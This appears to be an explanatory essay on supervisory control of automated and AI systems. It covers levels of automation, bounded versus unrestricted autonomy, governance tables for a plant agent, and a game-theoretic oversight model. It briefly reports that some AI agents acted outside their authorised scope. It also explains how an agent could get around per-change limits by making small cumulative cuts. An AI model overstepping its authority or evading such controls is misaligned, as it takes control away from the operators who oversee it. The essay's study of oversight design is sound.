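# Human-on-the-loop supervisory control and unrestricted autonomy in safety-critical systems

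## What supervisory control is and what the human does in it

In supervisory control, a higher level sets goals, limits or set-points for lower-level controllers that act by themselves. Power stations, chemical plants, aircraft and ships have relied on it for decades, and engineers now apply the same ideas to driverless cars and AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. People in all these fields disagree about how much a machine may do without a person's involvement. Under human-on-the-loop supervisory control, an action goes ahead unless a supervising person stops or changes it. Under unrestricted autonomy, nothing enforces a limit on the system's scope, and no person or independent mechanism can interrupt it in time.

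In a plant that makes polymer continuously, one local controller regulates the temperature of the reactor and another regulates the flow of raw material into it. Each compares a measurement with a target value, called the set-point, and adjusts a valve or heater to reduce the difference. A supervisory computer chooses the set-points. When the plant has to produce more polymer, or a different grade, the computer calculates new set-points, such as 190 degrees for the reactor instead of 180, and sends them to the local controllers. An operator in the control room monitors the process on screens and can change a set-point, switch a controller to manual or shut the line down.

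The local controllers are usually of the PID type, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If r is the set-point and y the measurement, the error is e = r − y, and the controller's output is

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt,

a weighted sum of the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. In the simplest scheme the supervisory layer touches nothing in this formula except r. The local loops do not need it from moment to moment, and if the supervisory computer stops they can go on holding the last values they received.

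### Two meanings of the term

Control engineers use "supervisory control" for the upper layer of a control system, whether or not a person is involved. *What is a supervisory system?* (Nimmo, 2007) traces this usage in the process industries to the early 1970s, when computers had little memory and few outputs but could change the set-points of electronic PID controllers. The name survives in SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, which utilities use to run pipelines and water networks remotely. Theorists use the term more narrowly still, for an algorithm that disables certain events so that a system never enters a forbidden state.

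Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, use the term differently. For Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who did much to establish the subject, the supervisor is a person. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, compare the supervisor to an office manager. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager. If a computer replaces the staff, the manager becomes a supervisor in Sheridan's sense.

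Sheridan and Hennessy give supervisory control a strict and a broad definition. Under the strict definition, the computer closes a control loop by measuring, acting, measuring the result and acting again, with only a blanket authorisation from the person. Under the broad definition, the computer need only condense data into a display, or expand a short command into detailed steps without checking how they turned out. The two can look the same to the supervisor, who sees and acts on the process only through the computer. Questions about autonomy arise mainly under the strict definition, because it is the only one in which the machine responds to new information without a new instruction.

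The engineer's meaning and Sheridan's can both apply in one plant, where software supervises the control loops and a person supervises the software. Sheridan and Hennessy describe two levels of computer beneath the person. An upper computer interprets commands and gives advice, and it serves many lower computers that each run a task. In the polymer plant, the upper computer is what a control engineer calls the supervisory layer.

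That leaves room for an AI system in the upper layer while the person keeps the job above it. Cetiner, Muhlheim and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed an early design of this kind in *Development of an Automated Decision-Making Tool for Supervisory Control System* (2014). Their decision-making program is meant for nuclear plants with several small reactors. When a component fails or degrades, the program identifies the courses of action still open, evaluates them and selects one for execution. It finds the options with fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams that trace how failures combine and what follows from them, and it updates these as equipment changes state. It makes the final choice using utility theory, which puts a number on how desirable an outcome is.

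The motive was partly economic, because small reactors lose the savings that come with size and staff are a large part of their running costs. The evidence was thin. The team demonstrated only the probabilistic part, on a simple model of a thermal-hydraulic loop, and acknowledged that nobody had yet shown highly automated control of this sort in nuclear plant operations. The design doesn't depend specifically on fault trees, so a model trained on plant data could take their place in the hierarchy. With either kind of software, an operator could set its goals, watch what it selects and overrule it, but whether anyone does so is a separate decision.

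### What the supervisor does

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions, which follow one another in a cycle.

- **Planning** is deciding what to hand over to automatic control and when to shut down. In the polymer plant, somebody settles on this week's output and on which sections will run automatically.
- **Instructing** is programming that plan into the computer.
- **Monitoring** is watching the automatic operation, which is normal most of the time, and adjusting set-points as it continues.
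- **Intervening** is breaking into the automatic loop, to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency by hand or to carry out repairs.
- **Learning** is drawing on experience to plan better. An operator who notices that the reactor overshoots its temperature at every start-up will write the next start-up differently.

The functions run at different speeds. Watching and adjusting affect each other almost immediately. An intervention leads to new instructions after some delay, and what the supervisor learns may take much longer to change a plan. A person can therefore perform one function diligently without performing another at all. For example, an engineer may write next month's operating plan but have no part in responding when a valve sticks tonight. Later lists treat diagnosis as a separate sixth function, between noticing a problem and acting on it.

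The human does not have to do all of this. In the nuclear plants Sheridan and Hennessy described, electronics triggered the emergency systems in extreme conditions, inserting boron rods and injecting coolant at high pressure. People took the follow-up actions and handled lesser faults entirely themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a more modest role is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the door. The door closes automatically, and the operator only intervenes occasionally to stop it.

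The human supervisor's work is intermittent and requires more thinking than hand-eye skill. A 1983 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quoted in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role…* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), noted that technology had moved the human from "continuous control element to that of supervisor". In 1984, the reason for keeping a person in that role was the belief that human supervisors handled non-routine situations far better than any computer, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for such situations. That belief is no longer safe as a general rule. Dickerson and colleagues, who work for the Commission, observe that some current systems match or outperform people at tasks once thought uniquely human. It is much less clear how far this applies to a plant in serious trouble.

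### In, on and out of the loop

The word "loop" causes some confusion here. In strict supervisory control the computer closes the control loop, so nobody is inside that one. When people speak of a human in, on or out of the loop, they mean the loop in which something decides on an action and carries it out. (Human factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for an operator who has lost track of the process, which is a state of mind and can befall someone with full power to intervene.)

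The arrangements differ in whether the system acts when the human says nothing, and whether the human can intervene. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless the human intervenes. With the human out of the loop, it acts and the human cannot change what it does.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, also draw the main boundary between decisions that require human approval and decisions that a supervisor can override. They would require approval for restoring service after a failure, where a mistake may do major harm, and accept an override for predictive maintenance. For balancing electrical load within milliseconds, they would remove the person because no human is fast enough, but keep preset safety constraints on the machine. This is bounded autonomy,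 in which a system operates without step-by-step approval but within limits that something other than the system enforces.

When software calculates a drug dose and a doctor must confirm it before the pump delivers anything, the doctor is in the loop. If the pump instead starts after ten minutes unless the doctor objects, the doctor is on the loop. Requiring confirmation is not automatically safe, because a patient who needs the drug goes without it if the doctor does not respond.

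Whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or neither depends on the action, so it can change within a single trip. For example, a robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel and keeps driving without input from remote staff. A staff member who is watching the car and can halt it is on the loop. If staff hear from the car only when it requests help, nobody is on the loop for the driving between requests. A person may well be in the loop for the request itself, if the car waits at a blocked lane until someone confirms a way round.

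An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, chooses a step towards it, carries out that step with tools such as a browser or a command line, and uses the result to choose the next step. Today, agents are usually built around a large language model. A chatbot that only returns text for a person to act on is not an agent in this sense.

A coding agent, which edits and runs software, can pass through all three arrangements in an afternoon without any change to the program or its capabilities. If it needs permission for every command, it stays idle until the developer responds. If automatic approval is on and the developer is watching, it keeps working unless the developer presses a key to stop it. Once the developer goes home, it keeps running commands with nobody there to stop it.

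Sharma and Pursiainen add a fourth arrangement, human-in-command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for calling someone. This is a newer name for Sheridan's planning function. The test misses this kind of control because a person can make the important decisions in advance and still be out of the loop for each action.

### Levels and stages of automation

Before the idea of levels of automation, designers tended to assign each task either to a person or to a machine. Their usual guide was a list Fitts drew up in 1951, which assigned judgement, improvisation and inductive reasoning to people, and speed, repetition and deduction to machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled vehicles that search the seabed and handle objects there. An all-or-nothing division made little sense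 for these vehicles, so they proposed a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reworded the scale into the form that most later writers use. The table paraphrases that form and adds the result of the silence test.

| Level | What the computer does | If the human says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | Nothing happens |
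| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action starts when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The action has already started |
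| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The action has started and the human may not know |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human | The action has started and the human may never know |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | The action starts, as it would whatever the human said |

If the operator doesn't respond, a level 5 system does not act, but a level 6 system does. Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. From level 7 to level 9, whether anyone is on the loop depends on how long the action takes and whether a person can undo it, which the list alone does not show. At level 7, for example, an operator who learns of a new reactor set-point a minute after the change can restore the old one before the temperature has moved far, but a doctor who learns that the pump has delivered a dose cannot take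 it out again.

A single number for the level of automation also cannot show that some parts of the work are more automated than others. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

The polymer plant could have either of two control rooms. In the first, the operator reads raw gauges, judges what is wrong and changes the set-points by hand. In the second, software merges the readings of several hundred sensors, suppresses the alarms it classes as consequences of other alarms, and displays the five that remain. The operator then chooses a remedy and changes the set-points by hand. Neither computer offers options or acts, so both rooms are at level 1. But the first two stages are almost wholly automatic in the second room, and if the software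 filters out the one alarm that mattered, the operator will still be free to choose the remedy but will choose the wrong one.

Dickerson and colleagues note that computerised procedure systems in nuclear plants may automate both the gathering and the evaluation of information and still need human oversight. The person overseeing such a system may have full authority to approve, veto or shut down, but will base those decisions on information the software has gathered and evaluated.

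## What makes autonomy unrestricted, and the arguments for and against it

Whether a system's autonomy is unrestricted depends on what would stop it from doing harm and who would answer for the harm if nothing did. Even a supervisor with full authority can have less control than the job title suggests. A system can also be tightly restricted without a supervisor. A thermostat in an empty house runs with nobody watching, and nobody worries about it because it can only switch a boiler on and off.

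### Three absences

As defined earlier, a system has unrestricted autonomy when it has no enforced scope and no one and nothing can interrupt it in time. In the full sense, no one is answerable for what it does either.

A system has no enforced scope if nothing outside it limits what it can reach or how much it can spend. If a company tells its purchasing agent to keep every order under £500, the agent may misread the instruction or lose track of it during a long task. If the company instead gives the agent a payment card with a £500 limit per transaction, the bank declines any larger payment, whatever the agent has concluded.

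The power to interrupt a program has to be timely and independent of that program. An emergency button cannot stop a payment that has already gone through. A program that decides when to stop cannot protect against an error in that decision, so the interruption has to come from a person or a separate mechanism.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses an older account of answerability from political science, in which someone is accountable when a forum can question them, judge their conduct and require them to correct it or face some other consequence. A log of an agent's actions may be evidence before such a forum, but it can't replace one.

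A system with no limits on its scope and no means of interruption is unrestricted for as long as it operates. Answerability matters over a longer period, because people have little reason to restore the missing limits if nobody has to explain a failure or pay for the damage. Answerability is rarely absent altogether, since a system nearly always has a legal owner. More often, the person harmed has no practical way to find out who is responsible.

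Enforced limits are enough to turn unrestricted autonomy into bounded autonomy, and a supervisor who can step in early enough turns it into human-on-the-loop control. Many real systems combine some enforced limits with some supervision.

### Capability and speed

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, and treats it as a developer's decision, separate from capability. By this definition, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot of autonomy, because it can run unsupervised all day. Its autonomy is still bounded, because it can do hardly anything with a single tool.

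More capable agents need stronger limits, because they may find gaps in restrictions that work on less capable ones.

Speed is also separate from whether a system is unrestricted. A fast system is hard for a person to interrupt, but its scope can be very narrow. An agent that sends one message a day to a firm's customers can be unrestricted, despite the long pause between messages, if nobody has the job of reading them or the password to stop them.

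### Four test cases

An airbag is a very narrow case of bounded autonomy. It inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, without human approval, and the inflation can't be reversed. Judged by speed and the absence of a human, it would be among the most autonomous machines in common use. But its controller can do only one thing, under conditions the designers fixed before the car left the factory. In many designs, a separate sensor must also register the impact before current can reach the inflator, so an independent mechanism can block a false firing. If the bag inflates without a crash, the injured driver knows which manufacturer to pursue.

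A **protective relay** measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. Operators in the control room learn of it afterwards. The relay cannot start a generator or rewrite its own settings, and an operator can usually close the breaker again, so this is bounded autonomy as well. Bounded autonomy can still cause harm. A relay with a wrong setting may disconnect a healthy line, which shifts the load to other lines, whose relays may then correctly trip. An outage can spread this way even though every device stays within its limits.

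A driverless car operating in a mapped area is harder to classify. The boundary counts as enforced scope if something other than the driving software maintains it. But the boundary only limits where the car goes, so it doesn't prevent the car from hitting a pedestrian inside the area. Any restriction on how the car drives there has to come from another layer.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a survey covering four engineering fields, describe several such layers. One is the control barrier function, a condition that every command must meet before it reaches the motors or brakes. Let h be the gap to the vehicle ahead minus the smallest acceptable gap, so that the car is safe while h is at least zero. The filter permits only commands for which

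dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. With α at 0.5 per second, the car may close the gap at 10 metres per second when h is 20 metres, but at only 1 metre per second when h is 2 metres. The allowed closing speed shrinks along with the margin, so h never falls below zero if the model behind the filter is right. A car with a filter of this sort, a map boundary and a company that answers for it has bounded autonomy. If the company removes the filter and provides no other check, the limits on the car's location remain but nothing restricts how it drives between its requests for help.

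An **agent with an open-ended goal and full credentials** comes closest to lacking all three restrictions. Suppose a small business owner tells an agent to increase revenue, gives it the administrator password, the company card and the email accounts, and goes on holiday. The goal rules out very little. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an agent's credentials determine what it can technically do, but not what its task permits. A single login may also give access to systems the owner never thought about. The agent could email every past customer or sign a two-year contract, and the software would treat either as authorised. The agent becomes bounded if the owner caps the card and withholds the power to sign contracts.

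Outsiders often can't tell which kind of agent they are dealing with. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which controls each one clearly described. Forty made clear the agent's access to tools, and 37 made clear that some record was kept of its actions. Only 6 clearly described a check before a consequential action, 2 a way to repair the action's effects, and 1 a way to challenge them. One person coded the documents. The agents may also have undisclosed controls, so these figures measure what the public can see rather than how safe the agents are.

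### The case for a supervisor

Bounded autonomy needs no supervisor during operation, so anyone who wants a person on the loop has to argue for it. The argument has four premises:

1. The system will meet situations for which nobody validated it.
2. Some of the errors it then makes are irreversible.
3. A supervisor catches enough of those errors.
4. The cost of supervision is worth paying.

If all four conditions hold for a task, the task needs a supervisor who can intervene. They may hold for only some of the tasks within a system.

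#### Situations nobody validated

Developers train and test AI systems on variation they can describe statistically. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that the worst infrastructure failures fall outside any such description, because electricity and communications depend on each other and a small fault in one can spread through both. A system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically in conditions it has no rules for. Al-Refai and colleagues mention a milder problem with GAIA, a language model that advises power-grid dispatchers. Its recommendations in rare events could be correct but late, or not urgent enough.

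Nobody has validated human performance in these situations either. Sharma and Pursiainen concede that stress and information overload narrow people's attention in a crisis and lead to more misjudgements. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on whether people or machines cope better. Designers can also avoid the problem by narrowing the task. Very little in the outside world affects how an airbag operates, for example, so few situations can arise that its designers didn't anticipate.

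Narrowing works only for systems that have little to decide. For broader systems, somebody would have to establish where the tested range ends, and Al-Refai and colleagues found no systematic account of this in any of the four fields they covered. A fallible human supervisor can still be useful without being better than the machine overall, provided the two make different mistakes and so are seldom wrong together. This condition can easily fail, for example when a reviewer sees only the agent's own summary of its work and so tends to miss whatever the agent missed.

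#### Errors that cannot be undone

Much of what software does is reversible, and some designers make use of this. Grid-Agent, a research system that corrects voltage and overload problems, tries its remedies in an isolated environment, has a second agent check them and can roll them back. In supercomputing, some recovery schemes pair each action with another that reverses it. If all of an agent's work were reversible, a person could inspect the results the next morning instead of watching it work.

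Usually, only effects inside the system can be reversed. Version control can restore a file, but it cannot recall an email that an automated test sent or a public release that somebody has already copied. The purchase of a non-refundable ticket can only be compensated for, not rolled back. Shi and DiFranzo therefore do not count a retry as recovery, since repeating a task whose effects have already reached the outside world may make matters worse. They would concentrate human attention just before the steps that are hard to reverse. Requiring people to approve every click would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, and they would soon stop reading what they approved.

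Some errors become irreversible faster than anyone can react, so human supervisors cannot catch some of the errors that most need catching. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore take the person out of millisecond load balancing.

But a person who is too slow to control an action may still be quick enough to make the decisions before and after it. Engineers choose a relay's trip settings long before a fault, and after the trip there is time for a person to approve the steps that restore the supply. Speed therefore rules out human supervision of particular actions, which need a preset limit or a fallback instead, but it is a poor reason to remove people from the slower decisions in the same system. How much time a person needs, from the first alarm to an effective response, has to be worked out for each task.

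#### Whether a supervisor catches enough

Supervisors can also make the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people, the AI and the two together performed. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 measured effects.

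Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the human-AI combination performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It outperformed humans alone (g = 0.64), though the researchers found signs that publication bias may have inflated this gain.

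The average includes both gains and losses. Combining the human and the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the human alone when the human was better, and a loss of 0.54 against the AI alone when the AI was better. One of the studies drew participants from the same pool for several tasks and used the same interface for each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also worse at judging when to overrule it. If so, a supervisor who once improved the average result may start to lower it as the system gets better.

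These results carry over only in part to a human on the loop. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision in every case after seeing the AI's output. A supervisor on the loop intervenes only occasionally, which leaves fewer chances to overrule a correct answer but also makes it harder to stay attentive. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and many of the participants were crowdworkers or students, whereas control-room operators are trained for the job.

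Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when a few errors do far more harm than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail decisions, where including people may be worthwhile if they reduce the rare, very harmful mistakes.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An AI makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 100 wrong. Ninety-nine of the errors cost £1,000 each, and one costs £10 million. A supervisor has an even chance of preventing the large error, but spoils 50 correct decisions at £1,000 each. Accuracy drops from 99% to about 98.5%, while the expected loss falls from about £10.1 million to about £5.15 million. In general, supervision pays if

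S × L > W × l + C,

where S is the expected number of severe errors the supervisor prevents, L is the loss from each, W is the expected number of harmful interventions, l is the average loss from each of those, and C is what the supervision costs. In the example, it pays as long as C stays below £4.95 million.

The values in the inequality are hard to determine. Severe errors are rare, so estimates of S are usually poor, and l can be very large because a mistaken intervention can itself cause a disaster.

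The operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, made such an intervention in 1979. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of who takes the blame when automated systems fail, recounts that a relief valve jammed open after an automatic shutdown and cooling water drained away. The operators believed too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. A journalist who had covered the accident later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

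However, the operators' instruments had misled them. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the tank the operators used to estimate it stayed full throughout. The automatic system was receiving the information they needed. The premise that a supervisor catches enough errors was false in that control room, though it might have been true of the same people with better displays.

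#### What supervision costs, and who pays

Human supervision requires wages and causes delay, and Elish identifies a harm to the supervisor as well. She describes a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident they had limited control over, and this protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

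Her most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman as she crossed the road with her bicycle. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking system that would probably have stopped it in time, but this was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, was looking down. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Uber had disabled an independent mechanism that could interrupt the car and relied on a person to do the same job.

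Certification can also push blame onto the pilot. Under the American rules Elish cites, an autopilot has functioned correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover fails, the pilot is the only component that can have malfunctioned. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control of the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the crew and mentioned only well down that Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor.

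If a supervisor attracts blame in this way, a company has a reason to employ one even when that person can achieve nothing. This is a strong objection to how some firms supervise, but not to every form of supervision. Elish says she is not arguing against automation, which she credits with making air travel much safer. She also describes a case in which the operators did not take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its technicians had no sign of the fault apart from patients who reported pain. The accidents became public almost two years after the first one, by which time months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Misplaced blame is more likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong.

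If a supervisor lacks the information, time or authority to act, S in the inequality is close to zero while C is unchanged, so the post fails the test on cost as well as on fairness. The post also disguises unrestricted autonomy, because the supervisor appears to be answerable and outsiders assume they could have stopped the system.

### How far researchers would let autonomy go

Mitchell and colleagues take the most restrictive position in the title of their 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. How much such a rule would forbid depends on where full autonomy begins. Feng and colleagues offer one answer by defining five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with an agent that has to research and write a report, keeping the model, tools and request the same at every level.

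| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, and may suggest steps | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks | Edits the plan or takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, and asks for advice | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes |
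| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential step | Approves, refuses or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reads the logs and can switch everything off |

Feng and colleagues call level 5 fully autonomous, and they think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, since small uncorrected errors can build up over many steps. They think it might be justified in two situations. In one, the material is so complex that users would introduce errors the agent would have avoided, a pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was the stronger partner. In the other, the agent works in a closed environment and its actions cannot affect anything outside it.

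That second agent is at level 5 but bounded, because the closed environment enforces its scope. A ban on unrestricted autonomy would allow it, unlike a ban on level 5. An agent at level 4 can come close to being unrestricted if its user approves every request without reading it. Feng and colleagues describe two agents, one that can earn money unaided and one that needs a single approval first. A safety test that measures only unaided success would rate the second as safer, even though that approval makes their risks similar. Feng and colleagues want an outside body to certify the highest level at which each agent may operate, but a level of user involvement doesn't specify what the agent can reach.

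Sharma and Pursiainen are more permissive, at least in their wording. They allow full automation for routine infrastructure operation too, if the system has a fallback and preset safety constraints. That is still bounded autonomy, so their position may be compatible with a ban on agents that have neither safeguard. For spacecraft and other remote robots with long communication delays, they accept either full automation or human override in routine operation, but leave strategic mission decisions to people. In hospitals, they would make human approval the default. Their classification is based on reasoning, and nobody has yet tested whether infrastructure runs more safely when operators follow it.

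Al-Refai and colleagues make the boldest claim for bounded autonomy, that unrestricted agents are not currently viable in any critical infrastructure. They regard as their strongest evidence that the most credible deployments are bounded in four fields with unrelated engineering communities: power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing, and communication networks. Power-system agents leave the calculations to conventional solvers or only give advice. In robots, a safety filter sits between the planner and the motors. Supercomputing agents need supervision before anyone trusts them to move work around or repair faults at scale. Network software such as LUMI turns an operator's plain-language request into an intermediate form before the request can change the network's configuration.

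The agreement shows what designers chose, but finding out what the limits achieve would require running the same agent with and without them. The four communities may not be fully independent, since many of their newer systems are built on the same kind of language model and share its weaknesses. Most of the evaluations used curated tasks or test systems, which include few rare events. Al-Refai and colleagues graded the works on five dimensions, including safety and security, and found no system that was strong on more than two or three, apart from tools built purely for evaluation. Of the 14 power-system works they graded, only Grid-Agent received the top mark for safety. The survey therefore makes a good case that unrestricted agents lack the evidence to justify their use in these fields, but most bounded agents lack it too.

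The limits can also create false confidence. According to Al-Refai and colleagues, robot designers rely on the safety filter as a backup but seldom measure how often the planner's output is unsafe. They also rarely determine whether the robot has a safe fallback when the planner and the filter are both uncertain.

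## Who holds authority: limits, overrides and what the law requires

A safety filter can stop a robot from hitting something, but somebody still has to decide which jobs the robot may do and who can take a job away from it. Those decisions define the robot's authority, which is what it may do without asking a human again, as distinct from what it is able to do. A supervisor who doesn't know the limits of that authority can't tell whether the robot is exceeding them or working normally.

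### From supervised to governed

Supervision gives a person the chance to notice trouble and step in. A governed system also has a written scope of permitted actions, enforcement outside the acting system, a named person who can revoke permission, and a record of who authorised what. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for it. Following earlier work on delegation, they hold that a user's broad intention does not authorise every step an agent takes towards it.

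Suppose the owner of the polymer plant installs an agent to cut output when orders fall or electricity becomes expensive. The plant has trips, which are automatic shutdowns triggered when a measurement such as reactor temperature passes a limit. The owner lets the agent lower throughput but not disable a trip. To define what the agent is allowed to do in practice, an engineer has to sort its possible actions. The percentages below are invented, and a real plant would derive them from its own hazard analysis.

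| Category | Examples | If the operator says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Read any sensor; lower throughput to no less than 95% of the operator's plan | The change goes ahead and the log records it |
| Notify | Lower throughput to between 80% and 95% of the plan | The change goes ahead gradually, and the operator can cancel it |
| Ask first | Lower throughput below 80% of the plan; raise it again after a cut | Nothing happens |
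| Forbidden | Disable a trip or change its limit; recalibrate a sensor; edit this table | Nothing happens, and the operator cannot approve it through the agent |

The limits are measured against the operator's plan because an agent could easily get around a limit on each separate change by making many small ones. If an agent may cut throughput by 5% at a time and does so every ten minutes, it will have cut throughput by 46% after two hours without breaking the rule.

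Raising throughput needs approval because it moves the plant back towards its limits, and the reason for the cut may still apply. Lowering it can also be dangerous, because material that flows through a reactor too slowly stays inside longer and may overheat. The engineer would therefore also set a minimum rate that no approval can override.

Maintenance staff sometimes need to bypass a trip, for instance to test its sensor. They do this under a separate procedure that requires its own signatures and does not involve the agent. If operators could approve a bypass through the agent, a tired operator could remove the protection by approving one plausible but mistaken request. Sensor calibration is also on the forbidden list, because if an agent made a thermometer read ten degrees low, the trip would activate ten degrees above its limit.

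#### Enforcement, revocation and the record

If the table exists only in the agent's instructions, nothing enforces it. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases on other organisations' computers. In the plant, a separate program can hold the only credentials for changing set-points. The agent sends it a request, and the program looks up the category, then passes on the change, waits for the operator or refuses. The trips run on their own controller, which has no connection to the agent.

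Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a layer of this sort for robots in simulation. The layer controls which abilities the robot may use, checks each proposed action against a written policy, monitors the action while it runs, and can roll it back or hand over to a person. Over 1,000 randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during an action, it reduced the rate at which robots continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. Designs that checked actions only in advance blocked forbidden actions just as well, but they detected none of the problems that developed later, while the full layer detected 61.3%.

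The designers ran this test themselves, on simulated robots. Almost 4% of unauthorised actions got past the filter, which is too many for protecting a trip controller. It is safer to give the agent no route to that controller and to use the filter only for actions whose failure the plant can survive.

The power to revoke permission should belong to a named person, such as the shift supervisor on the rota, because a general right held by "the company" doesn't establish who can act during the night. Revocation has to take effect in the program that holds the credentials and cancel commands already in the queue. Suppose the agent has started a 15% cut in throughput spread evenly over an hour, and the supervisor revokes its authority after 20 minutes, when throughput is down by 5%. The scope should specify whether the plant stays at that level or returns to planned throughput. Staying is simpler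 because the local controllers hold their last set-points by default.

Shi and DiFranzo point out that a log may list every command an agent issued but omit the version of the policy that allowed it. An investigator at the plant would then know that the agent had cut throughput by 18%, but not whether the limit that morning was 20% or 10%. An approval should specify who gave it, the exact action it covers, what the approver saw and when it expires. Otherwise the agent might treat an approval given at 2 p.m. as permission to repeat the action at midnight. Someone other than the agent should also check the outcome. Only 4 of the 63 public documents Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly described a check independent of the system that had acted.

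### When an agent should ask

A fixed table can't cover every situation. A 4% cut is normally trivial but could be risky while the plant is changing from one grade of polymer to another. An agent that recognises such moments could ask even when the table doesn't require it, but asking too often will wear out the person who has to answer.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model this problem mathematically. At each step, a trained agent, which the designers cannot alter, proposes an action. A control layer then chooses whether the agent will play (act alone) or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the proposed action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

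Each side has a value, which is the total reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The main result concerns games in which the two values share a common part:

V(agent) = Φ + U(agent), V(human) = Φ + U(human).

Φ depends on the behaviour of both the human and the agent. U(agent) depends only on the human's behaviour, and U(human) depends only on the agent's. This is a Markov potential game.

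Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation and its own value doesn't fall. U(agent) stays the same because the human's behaviour hasn't changed, so Φ cannot have fallen. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U(human), so it cannot fall if U(human) doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. In a game that meets this condition, any extra autonomy that benefits the agent does not harm the human.

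#### Where the assumptions fail

The condition on U(human), called the ask-burden assumption, is that people gain nothing extra from being asked. This may fail in a control room, where questions from the agent can help operators keep track of the process. An agent that stops asking would save them effort but leave them less prepared for the next fault.

The shared part Φ is a stronger requirement. An agent rewarded only for output and an operator who cares about safety have no reason to satisfy it. The easiest way to guarantee it is to give both sides the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their experiments. They subtract a large penalty λ for each unsafe action and small penalties for each question and each act of oversight. The theorem is then trivially true, because the two values are identical. The hard part is then defining the penalty, since somebody must list the unsafe actions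 for every situation, including unforeseen ones.

They also describe a version with different rewards, in which the human can only shut the system down. This version satisfies the ask-burden assumption if the human values letting the action proceed at least as highly as the agent does. This condition excludes the case people worry about most, where the agent gains from an action that harms the human.

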